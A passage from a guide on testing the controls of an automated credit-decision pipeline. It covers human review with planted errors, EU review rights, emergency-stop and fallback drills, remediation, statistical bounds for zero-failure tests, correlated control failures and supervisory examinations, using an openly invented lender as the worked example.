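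This calculation assumes that the lenient group approved everyone whom the strict group would have approved. The estimate is also imprecise because of chance, with a range of about 4% to 21%. A live trial that approves a small random sample of applicants whom reviewers declined would provide a more direct estimate, but with the cost and risk to borrowers described earlier.

### What makes review real

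A reviewer needs information, skill, time and the power to refuse. A tester can check each of these separately:

| Condition | Test | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Plant an error that is visible only in the original document | Reviewers see a summary, and nobody opens the document |
| Skill | Give trained and untrained reviewers the same planted errors | Both groups miss the same kind |
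| Time | Compare logged reading times with the length of the files | Decision on a 12-page file after 40 seconds |
| Power to refuse | Carry out an acceptance and an override, and count the steps | One click to accept, a form and a manager's signature to override |

Power is the easiest to overlook because it depends more on the organisation than on the software. Some of the lenders that Costello and colleagues studied had to follow the recommended limit strictly, and others needed senior management's approval to depart from it. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.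 A lender can provide both, and planted cases make feedback available within days, long before any loan defaults.

### European rights to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on contractual necessity or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have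 the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a member of the lender's staff signs off on the decision.

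The judgment sets no rate of agreement at which a lender draws too strongly on a score. Reviewers at the hypothetical lender follow 94% of recommendations, which could mean that the model is good or that they accept its recommendations automatically. A test with planted errors provides better evidence, because reviewers who catch few of the clear errors are very unlikely to be exercising independent judgement. A high catch rate would show that reviewers can and do depart from the recommendation, though it would not prove compliance.

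The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers more specific rights. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, they can ask the lender for a clear explanation, express a point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" makes these rights broader than those in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. At the invented lender, they would apply to referred applicants as well as to the 5,000 whom the pipeline declines automatically each month. If 5% of those 5,000 asked for a review, the reviewers would have 250 more cases a month.

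Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, though the duties for credit scoring do not yet apply. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. Catch rates are a more useful measure than awareness, because awareness is hard for a tester to observe and the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make people less likely to follow the discriminatory model.

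A tester can check the right to review by submitting invented applications that the pipeline wrongly declines, requesting a review of each, and recording how many refusals the lender reverses and how long each review takes. Half of the requests should point out the error, and the rest should only ask for another look. If the lender corrects only the errors that were pointed out, its reviewers are relying on applicants to find the mistakes, which an applicant who receives a vague explanation may be unable to do.

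## Testing the emergency stop, the fallback and the recovery

Reviewers correct one application at a time, so when a fault affects many at once, the lender has to stop the faulty part and decide applications another way until it works again. Stopping a fault can be much faster than repairing it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, took 17 days to fix its calculator. If the bank kept the system running during that time, it made roughly 110 more wrong approvals. Stopping the system on the first day would have limited them to about six.

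### Five responses to a failed component

| Response | When it suits | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all decisions | Nobody knows yet which decisions are wrong | Every applicant waits, including people with an urgent need |
| Stop approvals only | The fault loosens lending and the declines are sound | Creditworthy applicants wait, and anyone wrongly declined stays declined |
| Return to an earlier model | The fault arrived with the new model | Applicants whom the older model misjudges |
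| Use a simpler scorecard | A data source or the model service is down | People whose strengths show only in the missing data |
| Refer everything to people | Few applications, or a short outage | Applicants at the back of the queue, and anyone a rushed reviewer misjudges |

A scorecard assigns fixed points to a short list of fields, and the lender adds up the points. It is less accurate than the full model but can work without the component that failed. An earlier model often cannot, because it uses the same bureau data as the current one. If the lender stops only approvals, the software has to hold the applications it would have approved, because declining them would cause wrong refusals.

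Returning to an earlier version can also do more damage than the original fault. In June 2012 the technology department of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group upgraded the software that updated customers' accounts overnight. It noticed problems and uninstalled the upgrade without first testing the effects of doing so. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the two versions were incompatible, and more than 6.5 million customers were unable to bank normally. Most systems at RBS and its subsidiary NatWest were disrupted until 26 June, and those at Ulster Bank until 10 July (MoneySavingExpert, 2014). The FCA fined the banks £42 million. It blamed poor testing and risk management, and found that the group had not underspent on its systems. The failure affected accounts and payments, not loan decisions, but a lender that reinstates an old credit model takes a similar risk if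 field names or codes have changed since.

### Why neither approval nor decline is a safe default

When the model service doesn't respond, the software still has to handle the application. Refusing by default harms the applicant, though security engineers usually treat refusal as the safe choice. Suppose the invented lender's model service fails for six hours, during which 167 applications arrive. If the software approves them all, the lender lends about 330,000 euros to 42 people it would normally decline, and another 25 applicants skip human review. If the software declines them all, it refuses 100 people the lender would normally approve and 25 whom a reviewer would have seen. The refusal notices would also give false reasons, because nobody assessed the applicants' risk.

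The error at Commonwealth Bank of Australia led to wrong approvals, and the one at Wells Fargo led to wrong refusals. Only wrong approvals show up as loan losses, so a lender that judges its safeguards by losses alone may consider automatic refusal a success. When the model is unavailable, the software should instead record that it has made no decision, queue the application and tell the applicant to expect a delay. The tester can check this by switching off the model service in the copy environment, submitting an application, and reading the outcome, the notice and the reason code.

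### How quickly the queue grows

The invented lender receives 667 applications a day, and its reviewers handle an average of 100 (about 140 on a working day and none at weekends). If the lender stops all automatic decisions and refers every application to reviewers, the backlog grows by 567 a day, reaching about 1,700 after three days. Even with twice as much review capacity, it would grow by 467 a day. To keep up, the lender would need almost seven times its normal review capacity.

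A scorecard helps more than extra staff. Suppose it approves the 240 clearest cases a day and leaves all others to the reviewers:

| Response | Left over per day | After three days | After six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 567 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Twice the reviewer capacity | 467 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Scorecard and normal capacity | 327 | 980 | 1,960 |
| Scorecard and twice the capacity | 227 | 680 | 1,360 |

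The queue also remains after the outage ends. If reviewers have handled all cases alone for three days, the restored pipeline can decide most of the 1,700 waiting cases itself, but it will refer about 15% of them, or 255, to reviewers. The reviewers already receive as many new referrals as they can handle, so they can clear these 255 only by doing extra reviews. At 20 extra reviews a day, this takes about 13 days. If the lender expects a long outage, closing the application form may be kinder to applicants, who can then go to another lender immediately.

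### What makes a test severe but plausible

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires all but the smallest financial firms to maintain a programme for testing their digital systems (Advisera, *Full Text of DORA Regulation*). A technical standard under DORA requires continuity tests to include "severe but plausible scenarios" (EUR-Lex). The tests must cover outside suppliers that a firm depends on, and check whether critical functions can run on backup systems for long enough and then return to normal. Firms must also plan for cases where a function keeps running but its quality becomes unacceptable. For a lender, that could mean a system that keeps making credit decisions, many of them wrong.

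The British rules, set out in the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, also require firms to test against "severe but plausible" disruption. For each important service, a firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it could allow before the harm becomes intolerable, and then test whether it can stay within that limit. The scenarios it should consider include corrupted data, missing staff and the loss of a supplier. If a supplier runs the tests, the firm remains responsible for their quality. Both regimes cover banks, but other lenders need to check whether either applies to them.

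Neither text defines "severe" with a number. The Investment Association (2024), a British trade body, notes that regulators do not expect firms to stay within tolerance when a scenario is too severe or implausible. That gives firms a reason to choose mild scenarios. SureCloud, a software vendor with an interest in the matter, reports that the FCA found in March 2026 that some firms' tests were not severe enough.

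A better method is to make the scenario worse until the lender exceeds its tolerance, then ask whether anything that bad has happened before. If the invented lender's tolerance is 1,500 waiting applicants, it reaches that number after 2.6 days with reviewers only, 4.6 days with the scorecard, and 6.6 days with the scorecard and twice the reviewer capacity. A six-day outage is plausible, because customers of RBS and NatWest first noticed the 2012 failure on 20 June, six days before most systems recovered. Of the four responses, only the scorecard with twice the reviewer capacity would keep the lender within its tolerance for that long. None of the four would be enough for an outage as long as the disruption at Ulster Bank, which lasted about 20 days.

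A lender trying to stay within a tolerance may also switch to a poor fallback too soon. The FCA advises that firms should generally not try to stay within tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. It considers a degraded service appropriate only if the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair. The lender therefore needs a time limit for the fallback as well. If 5% of the scorecard's 240 daily approvals break the lending policy, that is 96,000 euros a day, and the lender reaches its limit of 1.6 million euros after about 17 days.

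### A drill from the first cut to normal service

The British rules mention tests on paper, in simulations and on live systems. A discussion on paper can show that nobody knows who may order a stop. It can't show how long the stop takes, so the main drill belongs in the copy environment. (US examiners may also look at whether a bank has tested how it suspends and recovers its AI systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).)

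The first drill should be announced, to test whether the technical steps work. A later drill can be concealed, to test whether people notice the alarm and act on it. In a concealed drill, only a controller and one senior manager know the plan, and alarms from a copy of the system reach staff through the normal channels. When someone orders a stop, the controller intercepts the order before it reaches the live system, and the engineers carry it out in the copy.

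The tester then cuts one component. A clean failure is the easiest to detect, so each cut also needs a harder version:

| Component | Simple cut | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau feed | No answers | Blanks that look like valid answers, or answers for one applicant in five |
| Model service | Switched off | Answers that arrive after the software has stopped waiting |
| Cloud region (a group of rented data centres in one area) | The pipeline's region goes down | The alarm, the logs and the fallback run in the same region |
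| Vendor | Its software stops | The vendor is insolvent, with no support and no date for a return |

Starting with the cut, an observer records the time of each event. DORA's technical standard likewise requires firms to log both when an anomaly occurred and when they detected it. In this invented drill, the bureau feed returns blanks that the software reads as "no debts", which causes 60 wrong approvals a day, or 2.5 an hour. The lender has replaced its weekly completeness report with an alarm.

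| Time | Event | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Tester cuts the feed | |
| 10:20 | Alarm sounds | 20 minutes |
| 11:05 | Analyst opens the alert | 45 minutes |
| 14:30 | Head of credit risk orders the stop | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| 14:40 | Last automatic approval | 10 minutes |
| 16:10 | Scorecard makes its first decision | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The fault ran for 4 hours 40 minutes and led to nearly 12 wrong approvals, worth about 93,000 euros. A faster alarm could have shortened the fault by 20 minutes at most, while an analyst with the authority to stop the pipeline could have shortened it by almost three and a half hours. The stop counts as complete when the last automatic approval is made, because applications may still be moving through the software after someone presses the button. The tester should check whether the lender can hold loans that the pipeline has approved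 but not yet paid out.

The lender needs to set the conditions for restoring normal service in advance. The tester reconnects the feed and runs several hundred queued applications through the pipeline without sending any decisions. If the results match those of a clean run, staff release the queue in batches small enough for the reviewers to handle. Applications that have waited for days need a new bureau query, or the pipeline will use old data to decide them.

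Once the drill works in the copy environment, the lender can switch the live pipeline to the fallback for a quiet hour, with the usual safeguards for a live trial. This can reveal problems that don't appear in the copy, such as an expired password. One successful switch is weak evidence that the next will work.

### Four weaknesses to look for

*Nobody has the authority to stop.* In the invented drill, the lender spent most of the time waiting for one manager. If the same fault began at six on a Friday evening and nobody could order a stop until nine on Monday, it would run for 63 hours and cause about 158 wrong approvals, worth 1.26 million euros. The lender should let whoever is on duty stop the pipeline alone, and require a second person's agreement only to restart it. An unnecessary stop delays about 28 applicants an hour, whereas this fault causes 20,000 euros of wrong lending an hour.

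*The fallback is out of date.* The lender may have corrected its current model for a rise in defaults, as in the drift example, but not the earlier model it uses as a fallback. Switching back would then bring back the error. The tester can check for this by running the fallback on last month's applications and comparing its decisions with the current model's.

If applications that reviewers decided by hand during a stop remain in the queue, the restored pipeline will decide them again. Suppose reviewers decide 300 applications during a three-day stop. If the pipeline later approves the same 180 that they approved, and nothing blocks a second payment, the lender would pay out 1.44 million euros too much. Other applicants might receive an approval and then a refusal. After each drill, the tester should check that every application number has exactly one final decision.

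*Logs are missing.* Logs stored in the failed region may disappear with the pipeline, and reviewers working by hand may not record which data they saw. To check for gaps, the tester picks 20 decisions from the drill, some made by reviewers and some by the scorecard, and asks someone who was not involved to reconstruct them from the records alone.

The British rules require a firm to test again after it makes improvements in response to an earlier test. For example, giving the analyst authority only helps if the analyst uses it, and the firm needs another concealed drill to find out.

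### Finding and repairing the affected decisions

An emergency stop protects only later applicants. To help the people already affected, the lender first has to find them all, starting with the longest period the error could plausibly have lasted. The two end dates reported for Equifax's score error are only two days apart, but the invented lender would receive 1,333 applications in that time. An industry average is a poor guide to how many of a lender's applicants were affected. The average for Equifax's error was about 12%, but a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren mentions a big bank that reported incorrect scores for 18% of its applicants. The lender should also look for related errors, which Wells Fargo found only in a wider review.

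Next, the lender reruns the decisions with the corrected value and everything else as it was on the original day. Suppose a three-week fault at the invented lender covers 14,000 applications and changes 1,680 scores. The rerun changes the outcome for 84 people, 50 of whom the lender had wrongly refused and 34 of whom it had wrongly approved. A new offer to the 50 must reflect their current situation, because some will have since borrowed elsewhere. If they are paying a higher rate, compensation for the extra interest may help them more than a second loan.

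Wrong approvals are harder to put right. Commonwealth Bank of Australia told affected customers that it would remove or reduce their overdrafts, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. ASIC reported that the bank also wrote off about 2.5 million Australian dollars, an average of about 230 dollars per affected customer. Suddenly withdrawing credit from people who depend on it can cause the hardship that the affordability rule is meant to prevent. A lender should therefore consider reducing the debt gradually or waiving interest.

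The lender also has to contact people without waiting for complaints, because an applicant can hardly tell from a refusal that the score behind it was wrong. Equifax, however, advised anyone who thought the error might have affected a credit decision to contact the lender. Each of the 50 people wrongly refused needs a new notice that withdraws the original reason. If the lender writes off part of a wrongly granted loan, it should make sure the bureau does not record this as the borrower's default. It should check the bureau's record again some weeks later, because deleted entries can return.

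The most urgent cases come first because some harm is irreversible. A new decision could not return the homes that Wells Fargo's customers had lost. Reints (2018), in *A Wells Fargo Error Led to 545 Mistaken Home Foreclosures*, reported that the bank had set aside $8 million for compensation and offered free mediation. It had contacted most of the affected customers, but not yet all.

Someone outside the repair team should verify that the work is complete. To check that the team found everyone affected, the verifier should recompute all 14,000 decisions from the original records, which takes software little time. Checking a sample is not enough. If the verifier examines 300 of the 13,916 applications classed as unaffected and finds no mistakes, the true share of mistakes could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That would be 139 people, more than the 84 the team found. The verifier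 should also check that each of the 84 has received the remedy, because sending a letter that goes unanswered is not enough to close a case.

The lender can also practise finding wrong approvals after a failure. After the drill with the bureau feed, the tester knows which approvals were wrong from comparing them with a clean run of the same applications. The repair team gets only the logs and has to produce its own list. If it finds nine of the twelve wrong approvals, the tester can trace the other three and see why the team missed them.

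## Judging whether the controls hold together

Each test so far covers one fault and the controls that should catch it, but the lender still has to decide whether the whole pipeline is fit to use. Counting passes and failures isn't enough, because some failures do far more harm than others and several controls can fail for the same reason.

### Limits written before testing

A lender needs limits on wrong decisions, losses and delay. The invented lender already tolerates up to 1.6 million euros of loans that breach its policy per fault, equal to 200 average loans. If 15% of those borrowers default and the lender loses 70% of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is 168,000 euros. Suppose the lender also accepts up to 100 wrong refusals per fault and up to 1,500 waiting applicants during an outage.

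These limits determine how long most faults may last. A fault that causes 150 wrong approvals a day can run for 32 hours before it reaches the limit of 200. One that causes a single wrong approval a week would take almost four years to reach it, so the lender also sets a maximum of 90 days for any fault.

US supervisors leave performance thresholds to the banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC, mentions a bank's "established performance thresholds" but gives no numbers.

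A small experiment shows why the limit must be set before the test. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a fault detector on a simulated system. They decided beforehand that the 95% upper bound on its false-detection rate could not exceed 20%. The detector made no false detections on 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%, so it passed, but it would have failed with a limit of 10%.

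### Results for the invented lender

The table applies the limits to invented results, most of them from earlier sections. Where an alarm leads to a stop, the stop is assumed to take effect 4 hours 20 minutes later, as in the drill.

| Fault | Control | Caught? | Detection delay | Harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of shared households read as zero | Yearly file review | Caught late | Up to 360 days | 2,880 wrong approvals | Fails |
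| Income feed fails for 8% of applications | Alarm at 10% missing | Missed | No alarm in a month | 288 wrong approvals | Fails |
| Same income fault | Alarm at 2.5% missing | Caught | 1 day | 11 wrong approvals | Holds |
| Bureau feed returns blanks | Completeness alarm | Caught | 20 minutes | 12 wrong approvals | Holds |
| Approval cutoff typed as 18% | Daily approval count | Caught | 1 day | 177 wrong approvals | Holds narrowly |
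| Downturn multiplies default odds by 1.8 | Early arrears | Caught late | About 4 months | 18,000 approvals that needed a reviewer | Fails |
| Wrong recommendations on referrals | Human review | 55% caught | No report of the rest | 39 wrong approvals and 39 wrong refusals a month | Fails after about 77 days (100 wrong refusals) |
| Model service down for six hours | Queue instead of a decision | Caught | Immediate | 167 applicants wait | Holds |
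| Vendor's payslip reader misreads income | Comparison with account data | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown | No verdict |

The control on the mistyped cutoff works only during office hours. If the alarm sounded at six on a Friday evening and nobody could order a stop until Monday morning, the fault would cause almost 400 more wrong approvals.

An untested control needs its own verdict, because leaving it out would overstate how much the tests covered. Zhu and Chang's system had 72 units to examine. They declined to score 17 because there was too little data for a fair comparison, and they lost one more at a later check. They also gave each question a separate verdict, so that a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another.

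### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester recomputes 300 randomly chosen automatic approvals and finds no discrepancy. If a share *p* of all such approvals were wrong, the chance of finding none in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations.

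After 300 clean recomputations, up to 1% of automatic approvals could still be wrong. That would be 120 wrong approvals a month, enough to reach the limit of 200 in 50 days, so the lender should repeat the sample monthly rather than yearly. After 20 successful drills, the emergency stop might still fail one time in seven (14% by the exact formula).

If a control fails even once in testing, the lender needs many more trials to support the same claim about its failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control software that learns by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the lender would need 299, 473 and 628 trials respectively.

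The bound describes a bad case, not the most likely one. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) as an estimate, which gives 0.13% for the recomputed approvals and 2% for the drills. They also warn that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose two safeguards fail independently and each passes all 20 of its tests. Multiplying their bounds gives a joint failure rate of up to 1.9%, but a 95% bound calculated for the pair is about 0.5%.

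### When the 3/*n* bound does not apply

The test must be able to detect a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. A tester who recomputes 300 loans with the lender's own faulty calculator will count zero errors, because all 300 results will match.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 approvals come from 12 days, 25 from each, a fault that lasted one day could affect many of them or none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a software vendor's research lab, uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 approvals are equivalent to about 88 independent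 ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4%. Kaur also points out that a hundred attempts, each building on the last, count as one trial, so exploratory sessions are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often they occur.

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no wrong approvals. A team that keeps drawing new samples until it gets one with no errors has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, without having repaired anything.

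*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives testers a way to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 400 tests revealed four such types, the estimate is 1%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The method needs test cases drawn at random from expected use, or from a distribution that differs from it in a known way, so it suits replays of real credit applications.

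Injected faults are not a random sample of real ones, because the tester chose them. If the controls catch all 300 injected faults, the 3/*n* bound applies only to faults drawn in the same way. Kaur shows that a clean result on test cases puts no upper limit on the real failure rate without an assumption that links the two. The real failures might all be of a type the tester never injected, such as a rent field that resets to zero. The lender can make the injected faults more like real ones by copying past incidents, both its own and other lenders', but these include only faults that somebody noticed. Separate catch rates for each type of fault are therefore less misleading than one overall rate.

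### Why catch rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose separate tests show that data checks catch 90% of wrong cases, the drift monitor leads staff to 70%, and reviewers catch 55%, as in the test with planted errors. If the controls fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 1.35%.

Reviewers never see automatic approvals, so 3% of the wrong cases among them get through. If the drift monitor reads the same faulty feed as the data checks and misses whatever they miss, the share rises to 10%. Out of 1,000 wrong cases, 100 would then get through, compared with the 13 or 14 the first calculation gave.

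Multiplying the controls' miss rates gives the combined miss rate if each rate is measured on cases that the earlier controls missed. But testers usually measure each control on its own set of faults, and a case that is hard for one control is often hard for the next, so multiplying these rates can understate how many faults get past all the controls.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for the same missile-defence task. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. The students had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

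In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped, as majority votes among three programs failed an average of 131 times, compared with 387 for a single program. A lender should therefore keep its second control but claim less protection from it than the multiplication suggests.

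The same concern applies when two controls run on one language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that errors become more correlated across models as the models become more capable, so moving one control to another vendor's model may not make the two independent.

### Looking for shared causes

Even a rare shared cause can outweigh all other ways in which two controls fail together. If it defeats both with probability *s*, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, the joint failure rate is

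*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a* × *b*.

With *a* = 10% and *b* = 30%, the joint rate is 3% without a shared cause. A shared cause that occurs in 5% of cases raises it to 7.9%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends making such failures less likely by using different signals, technologies and power sources. A lender can start by listing what each control depends on and testing every element that appears more than once:

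| Shared element | Controls that could fail together | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Completeness check and drift monitor | Send wrong values that look valid |
| Language model | Payslip reader and automated policy check | Give both the same misleading document |
| Interpretation of the policy | Affordability rule and its recalculation | Have someone who has seen neither work out the expected results |
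| Person on duty | Every alarm that needs a decision | Raise two alarms at once |
| Cloud region | Alarm, logs and fallback | Shut the region down in the copy environment |

The list will miss causes that nobody has thought of, so the tester should also send the same set of faults through each control separately and count the faults that both miss. Suppose that, out of 200 faults, the data checks miss 20 and the drift monitor misses 60. If the misses were independent, about six faults would get past both controls. If the tester finds 15, the pair lets through 7.5% of the faults instead of 3%, and the drift monitor catches only a quarter of those the data checks miss.

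This approach works because the lender is measuring rates of a few percent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare, as in aircraft. Even for a single system, supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

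### Fixed pass marks or expert judgement

A fixed pass mark lets anyone check whether the controls passed, and it prevents a manager who wants to launch a product from arguing a failure into a pass. But the mark can be arbitrary, as the customary PSI limits are, and a team that must catch 95% of injected faults can meet the target by injecting faults that are easy to catch.

Experts can consider information that a count omits, such as how the system works or how similar systems have failed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using this knowledge openly, because deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. But the available experts have often built the system or depend on its success. Commonwealth Bank had controls that would normally have caught its error, yet the error lasted four years.

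Kaur offers a way to combine the two. Let *K* be how many times worse it is to use an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. The lender should go ahead only if the test result is at least *K* × *O* times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If *K* is 10 and the odds are even, the required factor is 10. Distinguishing an acceptable error rate of 0.5% from an unacceptable 1% then takes 458 recomputations without an error; 300 would give a factor of only 4.5. If the experts put the odds that the system is unsafe at one to four, the required factor falls to 2.5 and 182 are enough.

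The experts' opinion still affects the outcome, but they have to state it as a number before they see the results. The lender should also set its limits on harm as numbers before it sees the results. The choice of faults should be left to people's judgement, preferably people outside the team that built the pipeline.

### When a failed test should block use

A failed test should block the affected part of the pipeline if the fault exists now, its harm would exceed a limit, and no other tested control would stop it sooner. At the invented lender, the rent fault meets all three conditions. It affects applicants in shared households and those who switched away from that option, so the lender can refer both groups to reviewers until it has repaired the form. If the lender cannot identify the applicants who switched, it has to stop all automatic approvals.

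The controls failed the downturn test, but no downturn has happened yet, so the lender can keep lending. It needs a deadline for adding a faster control and someone with the authority to tighten the cutoffs in the meantime.

Smaller weaknesses can also justify a block when they occur together. Checking the cutoff once a day is tolerable, and so is having no manager on duty over a weekend if alarms are rare, but together they allow more than 500 wrong approvals. US auditors of financial reporting use similar reasoning. CFGI's *CFO’s Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses* quotes a definition in which a material weakness can be one deficiency "or a combination of deficiencies".

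Sometimes a lender wants to use a new version before testing is complete. The Federal Reserve accepts this for models in urgent cases and suggests limits on use or closer monitoring. The 3/*n* bound can help set such a limit. If the tester has recomputed only 60 of the new version's approvals and all were correct, up to 5% of its approvals could still be wrong. To stay within 200 wrong approvals between monthly checks, the lender would have to limit the new version to 133 approvals a day, a third of the normal number.

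### When to test again

A verdict applies to the pipeline that the lender tested. These changes should trigger new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Relations between outputs, calibration, resistance to manipulation, drift monitor |
| New version of a vendor's product | Unchanged test files, repeat runs, errors injected into its output |
| New data source | Injected faults, alarm levels, list of shared causes |
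| Changed cutoff or policy rule | Replay of past applications, scripts for old faults, size of the referral queue |
| New reviewers or a new review screen | Planted errors |
| Real fault that no control reported | Every control that should have reported it |

Testers can easily overlook how a new data source affects the other controls. If the lender replaces its payroll check with a cheaper service that reads the same bank transactions as the affordability rule, each control may pass its own test, but the two are no longer independent.

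A vendor may change its product without telling the lender, so the contract should require notice. The lender should also keep submitting the same test files to detect unannounced changes.

Small model updates can add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a test. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, expects firms to assess the combined effect of a model's automatic recalibrations over a sufficiently long period. Suppose the invented lender retests only when an update changes more than 1% of outcomes. Six untested updates that each change 0.5%, affecting different applicants, would together change the outcome for 600 people a month. The lender should compare each update with the last version it fully tested, not with the previous update.

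A change in the applicants can make earlier test results misleading. Zhu and Chang's drift detector raised alarms in 29 of 45 batches that contained no planted fault. All 29 came from two demand levels that differed from the one used to set the detector's reference, while the 15 batches at the original level produced none. A lender that enters a new market should therefore rebuild its reference data before treating such alarms as control failures, and then repeat the tests that depend on that data.

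## How supervisors assess reliability

A lender that tests its own controls chooses which faults to test, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. A supervisor, the public authority that checks whether lenders are financially sound and treat customers lawfully, has to judge those results from outside. Its examiners may spend a few weeks with a system that the lender's staff have run for years. They can't repeat every test, so the most valuable evidence is what the lender could not select or prepare for them.

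An examination can run in eight steps. The examiners choose which systems to look at, request evidence, trace sample decisions, re-perform them, submit prepared test cases, witness a drill, question the reviewers and check whether earlier findings led to changes. The steps that take less effort mostly come first, because they help the examiners decide where to focus the more demanding ones.

### Choosing systems and requesting evidence

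Examiners should start with the systems that could do the most harm, regardless of the technology. The OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, follows this principle in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework it published for its examiners on 4 November. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems already in use.) For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

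The OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking includes a method for sorting uses of AI into four tiers. The method is based on seven factors: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026)). The top tier, "critical", includes real-time credit decisions, for example, and the second, "high", includes AI-assisted underwriting (Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026)).

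A lender could try to move a system into a lower tier by having people confirm its decisions. Suppose the invented lender asks two employees to confirm its 400 automatic approvals a day. Each would have to review 200 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes per application, hardly enough to open the documents. Examiners should therefore treat the system as automatic unless the lender can show that these employees catch errors.

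The lender's affordability calculator is simple arithmetic, but 3.2 million euros of automatic approvals depend on it every day, so it belongs near the top of the examiners' list of important systems. It may be missing from the lender's own list, particularly if the lender ranks systems by complexity.

Before a visit, examiners request the lender's limits on harm, test results, alert logs, override records, complaints, change history and vendor contracts. They should ask for the raw results with their original dates, so they can tell whether the lender set its limits before or after testing. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight worked.

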